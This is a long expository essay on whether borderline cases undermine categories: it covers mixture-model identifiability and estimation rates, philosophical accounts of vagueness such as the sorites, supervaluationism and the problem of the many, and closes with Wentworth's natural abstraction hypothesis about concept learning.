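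The bias comes from assigning every doubtful plant to the nearer cluster. Putting each plant wholly in one cluster doesn't by itself cause it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2013) describes a method that places each object wholly in one cluster but chooses the cluster at random, according to the object's probabilities. If the botanist assigned her plants this way, using the right probabilities, her tall group would have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. As a way of searching for unknown parameters, however, this method behaves very differently from soft assignment.

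Leaving out the doubtful cases is worse still. If the botanist discards every plant between −1 and +1 and averages the remaining tall ones, she gets about 1.78. Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, show how to use samples in which only the observations from a certain region carry labels. Their example is a test of electronic parts that ends before all of them have failed, so engineers know the cause of failure for only some parts. The other parts stay in the calculation without labels. The botanist could treat her doubtful plants the same way.

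The correct average of all the plants above the cut is 1.17, and this is the average a forester wants if she defines trees as plants above a certain height. It is biased only as an estimate of the centre of the bell curve that the tall plants came from. Kearns and his colleagues point out that k-means, the standard hard method, is meant to divide a population into distinct parts and describe each part well, while soft assignment is meant to describe the whole population as a mixture. They argue that the hard method will therefore tend to find clusters that overlap less.

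### Why overlap alone leaves nothing open

The simple argument relies on the assumption that nobody can know the average height of trees without knowing which plants are trees. Fisheries scientists face a similar problem when they want the average lengths of male and female halibut. Redner and Walker report that the lengths of halibut of a given age closely follow a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each sex, but that people can't easily tell the sex of a halibut. Most fish in the scientists' sample have no label, and a fish of middling length could be either sex.

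They can still find the averages from the shape of the whole distribution. In the example with means at $-m$ and $+m$, suppose the botanist knows that the clusters are equally common and that each has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of all the heights together is then $1 + m^2$. If she measures a variance of 2, she can conclude that $m = 1$ without classifying any plants.

If she doesn't know the standard deviation, $\sigma$, she can also use the average fourth power of the heights' distances from the midpoint, which equals $3(\sigma^2+m^2)^2 - 2m^4$. With unlimited data she would find a variance of 2 and an average fourth power of 10, so $2m^4 = 3 \cdot 2^2 - 10 = 2$. This again gives $m = 1$, and therefore $\sigma = 1$. Karl Pearson introduced this approach in 1894 in a study of the proportions of crabs. He had five unknowns (two means, two standard deviations and the share of crabs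 in one group) and had to find a suitable root of a ninth-degree polynomial.

Parameters are identifiable if the full distribution of the data would fix them uniquely, apart from which cluster gets which name. *Identifiability of Mixtures* (Teicher, 1961) began the systematic study of this property, and Teicher soon proved that mixtures of finitely many one-dimensional normal distributions have it. *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures* (Yakowitz, 1969) states a general test that Yakowitz and John Spragins had proved. By this test, a family of distributions gives identifiable mixtures exactly when no member is a weighted sum of finitely many others, with negative weights allowed. Normal distributions pass in any number of dimensions.

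In one dimension, two different mixtures of bell curves can't produce exactly the same distribution. To see why, suppose they did. Subtracting one from the other would leave a set of distinct curves, some with negative weights, that cancel out everywhere. Take the widest curve, or the rightmost of the widest if there are several. Far enough to the right, it is higher than all the others by any factor we choose, so they can't cancel it, and its weight must be zero. Repeating this step removes the remaining curves one by one, so the two mixtures must be the same.

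The proof relies on the tails of the distribution, where membership is hardly in doubt. With means at ±1, a plant at +4 is about three thousand times as likely to come from the tall cluster as from the short one. Unlimited data would include as many such plants as needed, however many others fell between the two means. Wu and Yang (2018) likewise note in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* that sorting objects requires the clusters to be separate, but that the parameters can be estimated accurately even when sorting is impossible.

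This answers the simple argument for anyone who takes "the average height of trees" to mean the mean of one component of a mixture. Both clusters can have exact means, spreads and shares even if a three-metre plant has a probability of exactly one half of belonging to each. The ecologist was therefore consistent in accepting the claim about parameters and rejecting the one about membership.

### What if the clusters can have any shape?

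Identifiability depends on which distributions the botanist allows. Suppose heights are spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres. If clusters can be uniform distributions, this population is an equal mixture of one cluster from 0 to 5 metres and another from 5 to 10. It is also a mixture of one from 0 to 3 metres, containing 30 per cent of the plants, and another from 3 to 10. Even unlimited data could not distinguish between these descriptions. The same can happen with distributions that rise to a peak. In *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*, Holzmann, Munk and Gneiting give an example in which one triangular distribution exactly equals a mixture of three narrower ones.

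If a cluster can have any shape, every population can be described in many ways. Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018), in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*, show that any way of cutting up the feature space then gives a valid mixture, with one cluster for each piece, even if the number of clusters is fixed. Cutting the earlier population at zero gives two clusters with means at ±1.17 and spreads of 0.80, the same figures that hard assignment produced. Those figures were biased when the clusters had to be bell curves, but without that requirement they fit the same unlimited data just as well as means of ±1 and spreads of 1.

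Ruling out strangely shaped clusters, such as half of a distribution with a vertical edge, doesn't settle which grouping is right. Aragam and colleagues show this with another example, a mixture of three bell curves. It is equally a mixture of two clusters in three different ways, because any two of the curves can join to form one cluster. Suppose a valley has equal numbers of plants in bell curves centred on heights of 2, 6 and 15 metres. Trees average 10.5 metres if the middle group belongs with the tallest, and 15 if it belongs with the shortest. This choice moves the average much further than the ten doubtful plants did.

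Aragam and colleagues show that separation between clusters can restore a unique answer. Their method approximates the population with many small bell curves, then groups those curves. It recovers the right groups if the clusters differ enough from one another compared with the variety inside each. They measure these differences between whole distributions, not between single plants. Boundary cases matter more here than they did for normal clusters, because overlap can prevent a unique answer when the shapes of the clusters are unknown. Two clusters with known shapes are identifiable even if they overlap heavily.

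Measuring more properties can also help. Newman (2025), in *Mixture models for data with unknown distributions*, imagines a basket of fruit in which the apples are red or green, with no colours in between. A model that allows only bell curves may treat them as two kinds of fruit. Newman's models let each property have almost any distribution within a cluster. Hue alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish one two-coloured cluster from two clusters of one colour each, but several properties can be, because properties in these models vary independently within a cluster. If red and green apples have the same range of weights and diameters, colour predicts nothing else about an apple, and a single cluster is enough.

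This replaces an assumption about shape with one about independence, which suits some data better than others. It suits trees poorly, because taller trees usually have thicker trunks. A model in which height and thickness are independent within each cluster might divide the trees into several groups to account for that correlation. The botanist could add the correlation to her model, but she would then be using knowledge of how trees grow to decide what counts as a cluster of trees.

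### How many plants would it take?

Nobody has unlimited data, and boundary cases make each observation less informative. Suppose again that there are two equal normal clusters with spreads of 1 and means at $-m$ and $+m$, and that only $m$ is unknown. If every plant had a label, $n$ plants would give an estimate of $m$ with a variance of $1/n$. Without labels, a botanist faced with a small $m$ has to rely on the squares of the heights, which average $1 + m^2$. Her estimate of $m^2$ has a variance of about $2/n$. A small error in $m^2$ is $2m$ times as large as the matching error in $m$, so the variance of her estimate of $m$ is about

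$$\frac{2/n}{(2m)^2} = \frac{1}{2m^2 n}$$

An unlabelled plant therefore carries about $2m^2$ times as much information as a labelled one. If $m$ is 0.1, that is 2 per cent, and the botanist needs about fifty unlabelled plants to replace one labelled plant. The approximation holds only for small $m$. The actual share is about 34 per cent when $m$ is 0.5, 73 per cent when it is 1 and 98 per cent when it is 2, so little information is lost without labels when the clusters are fairly distinct.

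The required sample is far larger when all five parameters are unknown. Redner and Walker calculated how precise the best estimates would be for two normal clusters with spreads of 1, when the smaller cluster contains 30 per cent of the population. Their figures imply the following sample sizes for estimating the smaller cluster's mean with a standard error of 0.1.

| Distance between the two means | Unlabelled observations needed |
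|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.3 million |
| 2 | about 22,000 |
| 3 | about 1,900 |
| 4 | about 570 |
| 6 | about 340 |

If the observations were labelled, about 330 would be enough at any distance between the clusters. Parameters that are identifiable in principle can therefore be impractical to estimate, but only if the clusters overlap a great deal. At a distance of 1, the combined distribution has a single peak, and people would probably not have given the two clusters separate names.

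Mathematicians have also studied the worst case, in which clusters may be arbitrarily close together. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (Heinrich and Kahn, 2015) corrected an earlier proof that had overlooked the possibility of two clusters merging into one. If there may be one cluster or two, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the sample size. A botanist may then need 64 times as many plants to halve the error, compared with four times as many in an ordinary problem. Wu and Yang proved that for up to $k$ normal clusters with the same spread, the rate is $n^{-1/(4k-2)}$ if the spread is known and $n^{-1/(4k)}$ if it isn't. With two clusters and an unknown spread, halving the error can take 256 times as much data.

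An example adapted from Heinrich and Kahn shows where the difficulty comes from. One population has equal clusters at −0.2 and +0.2. Another has 80 per cent of its members in a cluster at −0.1 and 20 per cent in a cluster at +0.4. All the clusters have a spread of 1. Both populations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.04, so they first differ in the average cube of the heights, which is 0 in the first population and 0.012 in the second. In a sample of 10,000 plants, chance typically moves that average by about 0.04. Two botanists could therefore predict the height of the next plant equally well and still disagree about whether the taller cluster contains half the plants or a fifth. Wu and Yang's results support this more generally. When the spread is known, the error in the overall distribution shrinks at the ordinary rate as the sample grows, but the error in the cluster parameters may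 shrink much more slowly.

Estimates for any particular valley improve faster than these worst-case rates suggest. Heinrich and Kahn recover the ordinary rate when the number of distinct clusters is known exactly. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) attributes the gap between fixed-population and worst-case results to a constant that varies with the population. In a valley with two distinct clusters, errors will eventually shrink at the ordinary rate, but the closer the clusters are, the more plants the botanist will need before that happens.

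### Which trees count?

All these calculations depend on the choice of population, which can matter more than the boundary cases. Suppose a wood has ten mature trees, each 20 metres tall, and 990 seedlings of the same species, each ten centimetres tall. If the seedlings count as trees, the average height is about 30 centimetres. If only the mature trees count, it is 20 metres. If we weight each plant by its volume of wood, the average is again very close to 20 metres. Even a botanist who is certain of every plant's species could not work out which average to use by measuring the plants more carefully.

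Weighting each species equally can also change the result. Imagine a region with 9,000 birches that average 12 metres and ten rarer species of 100 trees each that average 30 metres. The average over individual trees is 13.8 metres, while the average over species is 28.4. A forester estimating timber would use the first average and a botanist comparing species would use the second, and neither would be wrong about the region.

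Including trees from the past would add every felled forest and every extinct tree species. Including possible trees is harder, because somebody has to assign each one a probability. A complete list of the world's trees would not determine the probability of an oak that might have grown if an acorn had landed in better soil. The laws of nature might supply some of these probabilities, but only after someone had decided which soils, climates and seeds to start from.

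Unlimited data would have to include possible plants as well as actual ones. All the living trees on Earth give only a finite list of heights, and no mixture of smooth curves matches a finite list exactly. To apply the identifiability theorems, one has to imagine a process that could produce plants indefinitely. Plant growth and competition may come close to being such a process, but a botanist still has to decide which conditions to hold fixed.

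The choice of population can also change which plants are boundary cases. For example, the gardeners' three-metre plant was probably a shrub, but when trees were nine times as common as shrubs, it was about equally likely to be either, even though the clusters' means and spreads stayed the same.

### When the parameters are underdetermined

Boundary cases leave a parameter underdetermined if it is an average over the members of a category and nothing settles which things are members. The mean can then vary by up to $\varepsilon d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of doubtful members and $d$ is the difference between their average and that of the clear members. In the database that Scheffer and colleagues used, some contributors had recorded 9.2 per cent of the tree species as shrubs. If those species were, say, eight metres shorter on average than the rest, leaving them out would raise the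 average maximum height of a tree species by about 0.7 metres. For apples and oranges, $\varepsilon$ is practically zero, so boundary cases have practically no effect on the mean.

The claim is false if the population is fixed and the parameters belong to a mixture from a known, identifiable family. The full distribution then determines every cluster's mean, spread and share, however many plants lie between clusters and however uncertain their membership remains. With a finite sample, boundary cases make the parameters harder to estimate, but the parameters still have definite values.

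If the family of distributions is not fixed, the claim can be true again even with unlimited data. When the clusters barely overlap, requiring bell curves gives almost the same parameters as cutting the population in two. With means at ±2, for example, the two approaches differ by only 0.02 in the mean and 0.03 in the spread. The difference can be much larger if there is a group of plants in the middle. In the valley with peaks at 2, 6 and 15 metres, the average height of a tree is either 10.5 or 15 metres, depending on which cluster the middle group joins.

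## Is there a fact about whether a borderline tree is a tree?

A botanist can know the exact average height of a valley's trees without knowing whether the gardeners' three-metre plant is one of them, but the gardeners still want to know. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such questions have answers, and much of the debate concerns an ancient puzzle about heaps.

### The argument, a centimetre at a time

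One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. By this reasoning, even a million grains are not a heap. Historians usually credit this puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name, the sorites, comes from the Greek word for a heap.

The puzzle applies equally to "tree". Imagine a row of full-grown woody plants, each with three stems, that differ only in height. The first is 15 metres tall, each plant after it is a centimetre shorter than the one before, and the last is 50 centimetres tall. The gardeners' plant is in the row, at 3 metres.

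1. The 1,500-centimetre plant is a tree.
2. If the 1,500-centimetre plant is a tree, so is the 1,499-centimetre plant.
3. If the 1,499-centimetre plant is a tree, so is the 1,498-centimetre plant.
4. The same holds for every later pair, down to: if the 51-centimetre plant is a tree, so is the 50-centimetre plant.
5. Therefore, the 50-centimetre plant is a tree.

Each step assumes that "tree" is what the philosopher Crispin Wright calls tolerant, meaning that if the word applies to one thing, it also applies to anything that differs only slightly in the relevant respect. The argument also works backwards. The 50-centimetre plant is not a tree, and an extra centimetre never turns a plant into a tree, so the 15-metre plant is not a tree either. But anyone who rejects a step seems to accept that somewhere in the row a tree stands next to a plant that is one centimetre shorter and not a tree.

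The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets out four possible responses: deny that logic applies to words like "tree", reject a premise, reject the reasoning, or accept the absurd conclusion. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell denied that logic applies, because they thought it was meant for a precise language and that vagueness was a defect. A forester who replaces "tree" with "woody plant at least four metres tall" is following their advice. Under her definition, the argument fails at the step from 400 to 399 centimetres. But the gardeners were arguing about the ordinary word, and most philosophers now want an answer that covers ordinary words. They usually reject a premise, though they disagree about what is wrong with it.

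### A boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists think that one of the steps is false. There is a shortest tree in the row, perhaps at 412 centimetres, and nobody can find out which plant it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, holds that the boundary depends on how people are disposed to use the word, so two communities that used "tree" in exactly the same way could not have different boundaries for it.

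Williamson explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a gardener calls the 412-centimetre plant a tree. She is right, but only by luck. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary might have been at 413 centimetres, and she would have said the same thing and been wrong. She can know that a plant is a tree only if slightly shorter plants are trees too. She can therefore know that the 15-metre plant is a tree, but not the 412-centimetre one.

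Epistemicists can keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but they have to accept a sharp boundary that most people find incredible. In the encyclopedia article *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) observes that neither our concept of baldness nor our linguistic practice specifies an exact number of hairs. Similarly, neither seems to specify an exact size in centimetres for a tree. Epistemicists reply that the way we use a word can fix a boundary without anyone specifying it, but nobody can say how. Even if someone proposed a rule for deriving the boundary from use, we could test it only by checking whether it gave the right boundary, which nobody knows.

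Delia Graff Fara defended a version in which the boundary moves with the speaker's interests. The boundary never falls between the two plants the speaker is comparing, so each step is true while she considers it.

If Williamson is right, the physical facts and the facts about language use together determine whether each plant in the row is a tree, so one of the two gardeners is mistaken, although neither can discover who. The boundary depends on usage as well as on the plants, since the same row could have a different boundary in a community that used the word "tree" differently.

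### Every way of drawing the line

Kit Fine developed a different answer, known as supervaluationism, in 1975. On this view, people's use of "tree" settles the clear cases but not an exact boundary. There are many admissible ways to make the word precise, all of which agree on the clear cases. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

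Suppose the admissible ways are the 400 minimum heights from 201 to 600 centimetres. The gardeners' plant is a tree under the 100 minimums from 201 to 300 centimetres and not a tree under the rest, so "It is a tree" and "It is not a tree" are each neither true nor false. But whichever minimum we choose, the plant either reaches it or doesn't, so "It is a tree or it is not a tree" is true, although neither half is. "If it is a tree, so is every taller plant in the row" is also true.

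Each of the 400 doubtful steps in the sorites fails for exactly one choice of minimum height. The step from 300 to 299 centimetres, for example, fails only if the minimum is 300. So none of these steps is either true or false. But the claim that every step holds is false, because one step fails whichever minimum is chosen.

It follows that the sentence "somewhere in the row, a tree is next to a plant that is not a tree" is true. This sounds like the hidden boundary that epistemicists believe in. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require the same plant to be the shortest tree on every admissible meaning, and no plant is. Critics still find it odd that a statement can be true of some plant without being true of any particular plant.

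Another problem is that proof by contradiction can fail in the standard version of supervaluationism when a statement contains "definitely". For example, "it is a tree, but not definitely a tree" can't be true. If the first half is true, the plant is a tree on every admissible meaning, but then it is definitely a tree and the second half is false. Ordinarily, we could conclude that the statement's denial is true. But for the gardeners' plant the denial isn't true either, because the plant counts as a tree on 100 of the minimum heights and isn't definitely a tree on any of them. *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy* (Barnes and Williams, 2009) discusses this problem.

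It is also unclear why the admissible heights should stop at 201 and 600 centimetres. If "tree" has no sharp boundary, "admissible meaning of 'tree'" probably doesn't have one either. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it is a problem for any theory that divides the row into clear trees, doubtful cases and clear non-trees.

The logician Stanisław Jaśkowski had earlier proposed a logic in which a statement is true if it is true on at least one way of making the word precise, whereas Fine requires it to be true on every way. In Jaśkowski's logic, "it is a tree" and "it is not a tree" are both true of the gardeners' plant. "It is a tree and it is not a tree" is not true, because no single way of making the word precise makes both parts true.

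On Fine's theory, the physical facts and the facts about how people use the word "tree" do not together determine whether the plant is a tree, so measuring the plant again or interviewing more speakers would not help. People could settle the matter by adopting a minimum height, but that would change the meaning of the word.

### Degrees of truth

Height comes in degrees, so perhaps truth does too. Suppose the truth of "this is a tree" rises evenly from 0 for the 200-centimetre plant to 1 for the 600-centimetre plant. For the gardeners' plant it is 0.25. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, which many degree theorists use, if a statement has truth $a$, its denial has truth $1-a$. Two statements joined by "or" have the higher of their two values, and two joined by "and" have the lower. "If A, then B", where A has truth $a$ and B has truth $b$, has the value

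$$\min(1,\ 1-a+b)$$

Each doubtful step in the sorites lowers the degree of truth of "this is a tree" by 0.0025, so the step itself has a truth of 0.9975. This could explain why each step looks acceptable even though the conclusion is completely false. Some degree theorists call the argument valid but reject it because its premises are not all fully true. Kenton Machina suggested instead that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By his standard the argument is invalid, because every premise has a truth of at least 0.9975 and the conclusion has a truth of 0.

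Critics ask why "the plant is a tree" should be true to degree 0.25 and not 0.26. They also doubt that all cases fit on one scale. A bushy plant five metres tall and a three-metre plant with a single neat trunk may each be more like a tree in one respect, without either being more of a tree overall. The numbers also leave a sharp boundary in this example, between 600 centimetres, where the statement is fully true, and 599, where it is not.

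If physical facts and language use fix the exact degree, they leave nothing undetermined, and the complete answer to the gardeners is 0.25. Otherwise, the degree itself is undetermined.

A mixture model also gives the plant a number between 0 and 1, but this number is a probability. With three trees for every shrub, the model for the imaginary valley gives the gardeners' plant a probability of about 0.26 of belonging to the tall cluster. The table below compares the approaches, and its last column takes "tree" to mean "member of the tall cluster".

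| Statement about the plant | Supervaluationism | Łukasiewicz's degree of truth | Mixture model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a tree | neither true nor false | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| It is not a tree | neither true nor false | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| It is a tree or it is not | true | 0.75 | 1 |
| It is a tree and it is not | false | 0.25 | 0 |

The model's probability measures the botanist's uncertainty about which cluster the plant came from. A halibut with a 50 per cent chance of being female is not half female, and a scientist can dissect it to find out its sex. The gardeners already know all the physical facts about their plant, so a degree of truth can't represent a fact they have missed. The probability and the degree of truth can also differ for clear cases. If a plant behind a wall is equally likely to be a tall oak or a lavender bush, the probability that it is a tree is one half,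 but the degree of truth is either 1 or 0. Unlike the degree of truth, the probability also depends on how common trees are in the valley.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed degrees that follow the rules of probability, so "it is a tree or it is not" always has the value 1. Her degrees would match the last two rows of the mixture model's column, but they don't measure ignorance about a hidden label. A statistician who regards clusters as convenient descriptions might use soft assignment without believing in hidden labels either, but her numbers would still change with the mix of plants in the valley.

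### Where do the borderline cases come from?

Some philosophers start instead from how people classify things. Diana Raffman considers someone who walks along such a row and classifies each plant in turn. At some point the walker switches from "tree" to "not a tree". Raffman suggests that after the switch she would also say that the last few plants are not trees, although she has just called them trees. She therefore never classifies two neighbouring plants differently at the same time. Critics object that this explains a person's answers, while the sorites is about heights. If Raffman is right, physical facts and language use could settle which plants count as trees at a given moment, but only if the facts about use include the speaker's state of mind.

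Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, from the psychology of concepts, offers another explanation. It treats a concept as a region in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. Each concept has a prototype, its most typical example, and a thing falls under the concept whose prototype is closest to it. If the prototypes are single points, only cases exactly halfway between two of them are borderline. That wrongly excludes colours that are on the border between red and orange but clearly a bit more red than orange.

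*Vagueness* (Douven, Decock and colleagues, 2011) solves this by replacing each prototypical point with a region, since people usually find many shades typical of red. Each way of choosing one point from every region gives a set of boundaries, drawn halfway between the chosen points. A case is borderline if it falls on a boundary in at least one of these sets.

Suppose, with invented figures, that typical shrubs are 0.5 to 1.5 metres tall and typical trees are 5 to 8. The lowest possible boundary is 2.75 metres, halfway between the shortest typical shrub and the shortest typical tree. The highest is 4.75 metres, halfway between the tallest of each. Heights between these boundaries form a borderline band 2 metres wide. That is half the combined width of the two typical ranges, and Douven and colleagues prove that this ratio holds whenever there is only one axis. The gardeners' plant is inside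 the band but nearer to the typical shrubs, so it is borderline but more a shrub than a tree.

This account implies that concepts with a wider range of typical cases should have wider borders, which experiments on how people classify doubtful items could test. Douven and colleagues give the example of a person who finds wavelengths of 500 to 520 nanometres typically green, 570 to 580 typically yellow and 650 to 660 typically red. The border between green and yellow should then run from about 535 to 550 nanometres, and the narrower border between yellow and red from about 610 to 620.

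The account could also supply the numbers that degree theorists need. In *What is Graded Membership?*, Decock and Douven use conceptual spaces to work out degrees of membership. One way is to calculate the proportion of possible boundaries that have a thing inside the concept. If every pair of a typical shrub and a typical tree counts equally, the gardeners' plant falls on the tree side of only about 4 per cent of the boundaries.

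The band depends on the scale, as the clusters did. If we measure height in doublings, the band runs from about 1.6 to 3.5 metres. The gardeners' plant is still borderline, but it is now more of a tree than a shrub. Douven and colleagues treat uncertainty about the distances as a possible source of higher-order vagueness, because it blurs the edges of the band. They accept that the theory works best for perceptual concepts such as colours and don't claim to have solved the sorites.

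Each choice of a typical shrub and a typical tree draws a line between shrubs and trees, much as each of Fine's admissible meanings does, but Douven and colleagues also explain where the choices come from. Facts about people determine, at least roughly, which cases are borderline, but neither these facts nor the physical ones determine whether a borderline plant is a tree or a shrub.

### Could the world itself be vague?

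So far, the vagueness has been in words, concepts or what people know. In 1978 Gareth Evans published a short argument that objects themselves cannot be vague. His argument is about identity, so it needs a different example. Suppose one stem grows by a gate and another by a wall, and the root that joined them has half rotted away. Call the plant by the gate G and the plant by the wall W, and suppose the world itself does not settle whether G and W are the same plant.

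1. It is indeterminate whether G is W.
2. It is not indeterminate whether G is G.
3. So W has a feature that G lacks, namely that it is indeterminate whether it is G.
4. A single thing cannot both have and lack a feature, so G is not W.

Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, points out that this conclusion does not yet contradict the first line. Evans also needs to show that if G is not W, then G is determinately not W, which a believer in vague objects can deny. Priest also constructs a model in which the argument fails. In this model, a vague object corresponds to a different precise object on each way of making things precise. On one way, G and W are both the whole two-stemmed plant, and on another they are two separate plants. It is then indeterminate whether G is W, but it doesn't follow that they are different. The model has to restrict the familiar principle that if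 G is W, one can swap their names without changing whether a statement is true. The principle can fail for statements about what is determinate.

Objects might also have vague boundaries even if identity is always determinate. The Nepalese name Sagarmāthā and the Tibetan name Chomolungma definitely refer to the same mountain, Everest, although it has no exact edge. Priest tries to show only that Evans failed to rule out vague objects, not that they exist. In *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, Heck finds little agreement even about what the dispute is.

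Barnes and Williams defend vagueness in the world without relying on vague identity. They think some indeterminacy may be a basic feature of reality that can't be defined in simpler terms. Their example is Fred, a foetus at an intermediate stage of development. They suppose it is indeterminate whether he has the mental capacities that would make him a person. On their view, Fred either is a person or isn't, with no third status in between, but it is unsettled in reality which he is.

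Barnes and Williams use possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. If it is unsettled whether Fred is a person, more than one of these descriptions does not definitely misrepresent reality. Fred is a person in some of those and not in others. This resembles supervaluationism, but Barnes and Williams don't define truth as truth in all those descriptions. They hold that "Fred is a person" is either true or false and that it is unsettled which, so they can keep ordinary logic.

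Some philosophers say they cannot understand this sort of indeterminacy without a definition. Barnes and Williams reply that anyone who understands the ordinary idea of indefiniteness can ask whether it comes from the world or from how we represent the world. Matti Eklund was not persuaded, as Barnes and Williams acknowledge in *Response to Eklund*. Darby and Pickup (2019) raise a different objection, based on physics. In *Modelling deep indeterminacy*, they argue that quantum mechanics may involve a deeper indeterminacy that complete descriptions cannot represent, so they use incomplete ones.

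Barnes and Williams mention one way to find the source of indefiniteness, which is to imagine making all our words precise and ask whether anything would still be unsettled. For the gardeners' plant, probably nothing would be. Once they agree on a minimum height of four metres, the plant is not a tree, so its borderline status seems to come from the word. But if a plant were almost exactly four metres tall, with dying cells flaking off its tip, it might still be unsettled whether those cells were part of the plant. If this unsettledness is in the world, as Barnes and Williams think possible, then the physical facts are partly unsettled, and no convention about "tree" would settle them.

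### One apple or a million?

Even a clear example of a category can have unclear physical boundaries. Suppose a bowl clearly contains one apple. Water is always evaporating through the apple's skin, so at any moment some molecules are neither clearly part of it nor clearly separate from it. If there are just twenty such molecules (a real apple would have vastly more), including or leaving out each one gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, slightly different collections of molecules. They are all round and red, and none is a better candidate than the rest for being the apple. If they are all apples, the bowl contains over a million; if none is, it contains no apples; and choosing just one of them seems arbitrary.

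Peter Unger named this the problem of the many in 1980. Peter Geach published a similar puzzle in the same year, about a cat that has 1,000 hairs and sits on a mat. The cat minus any single hair would still be a cat, so there seem to be 1,001 cats on the mat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* surveys the replies. Unger concluded that there are no clouds, and by the same reasoning there would be no apples. Other philosophers accept that there are a million apples where we would count one. Ned Markosian thinks it could be a brute fact that only one of the collections forms an object. Geach held that things can differ as collections and still be the same cat. Many philosophers reject this because one collection contains a hair, or in our case a molecule, that the other lacks, and they think the same thing can't both contain it and lack it.

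One of David Lewis's two replies in *Many, but Almost One* (1993) relies on supervaluationism. Speakers have never decided which collection counts as the apple, but every acceptable way of deciding picks exactly one. "There is one apple in the bowl" is therefore true, although no particular collection is definitely the apple. In *Many Many Problems* (2003), Weatherson discusses several objections to this kind of reply, including Neil McKinnon's claim that nobody can give a plausible theory of which decisions are acceptable.

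Lewis's other reply allows that all the collections are apples but denies that we should count them as a million. Any two of them are almost identical, since they differ by at most twenty water molecules, which weigh less than a billionth of a billionth of a gram. Lewis thought that people ordinarily count almost identical things as one. They sometimes count by other standards too. For example, if two roads merge for a short stretch, a man crossing there would count them as one road.

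Lewis saw that this doesn't cover every case. If a house has an attached garage, it may be unclear whether the garage is part of the house. The building with the garage and the building without it are not almost identical, yet there is only one house. An apple with a long stalk and two leaves attached raises the same difficulty. In *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, López de Sa (2014) takes up another of Lewis's suggestions, that people count only things that don't overlap. The apple with its leaves overlaps the apple without them, so people count one apple. But people don't always count this way, since they can count three ways to walk to the office even if all three begin with the same driveway.

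On Lewis's supervaluationist reply, the physical facts and the way people use language determine that there is one apple, but not which molecules make it up. If people count by near-identity, those facts may leave nothing undetermined, because every candidate is an apple and all the candidates count as one. On Markosian's view, exactly one collection of molecules is determinately the apple, but the facts about the molecules and the word "apple" might not fully explain why.

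## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim, and what do its theorems prove?

Two gardeners can argue about whether a borderline plant is a tree only if both already have the concept "tree". John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is one explanation of why they both do. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone instructing a machine about trees, or checking what it has learned about them, needs to know whether it groups plants roughly as people do, and if the hypothesis is right, it often will.

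### A claim about the world and a claim about minds

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that a low-dimensional summary, meaning one made of relatively few numbers, can contain nearly everything about an object that matters far away. It also claims that a wide variety of minds will come to use such summaries as concepts.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to the theory, gives the example of a gas in an isolated container. The molecules move so chaotically that even a complete list of their positions and velocities soon becomes useless for predicting the gas, and only their average energy remains useful. So "far away" can mean later in time as well as distant in space.

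An oak's genes help predict things far away because many other oaks share them, while the position of one of its leaves hardly helps at all. Wentworth imagines that the Earth is destroyed and a single tree survives. Much of the tree's DNA sequence would then be useless for predicting anything else, and so would no longer be a natural abstraction. A good summary of a plant therefore depends on what else exists, just as the three-metre plant's chance of being a tree depended on its neighbours.

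The main everyday evidence for the claim about minds is that people learn words from few examples. A one-megabyte image file has 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible files. Someone who considered every possible rule for sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need about that many labelled examples to settle on one. People usually need between one and five. They must have noticed a fairly small number of groups before anyone taught them the word, and different people must have noticed much the same groups despite having seen different dogs.

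One reader added that a child who learns "dog" already has concepts such as "animal", "head" and "leg", so the child has only a few differences left to notice. The argument is good evidence that the list is short, but weaker evidence that the world makes it short, because children also have the same type of brain, which could explain some of the agreement.

### Can a concept be very close to "tree" without being the same?

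Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. A mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but he thinks no different natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree". Similarly, he doesn't expect two people to have intuitive notions of snow that differ only very slightly, though a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island might have no concept of snow and other people might divide it into many sorts. If he is right, a few examples are enough to teach a word because the learner has no nearly identical concepts to rule out.

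People can write definitions that differ as little as they like, such as "woody plant over four metres" and "woody plant over 4.01 metres". Wentworth accepts this, because he doesn't think the brain represents word meanings as definitions.

A reader objected that people's concepts should vary continuously with their values, ways of thinking, experience and senses. The reader's analogy was a computer choosing the 100 colours that reproduce a picture of a dog with the least error. The chosen colours shift slightly if the programmer measures error on a different colour scale, if the algorithm takes shortcuts, or if the picture shows a slightly different dog or the same dog from another angle.

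Wentworth replied that the important words were "slightly different". He described points in six main clusters that also form two groups from top to bottom and three from left to right. Different algorithms will find slightly different parameters and membership probabilities, but they will find six clusters, three, two or perhaps one big one. He doesn't expect a continuous series of answers in between.

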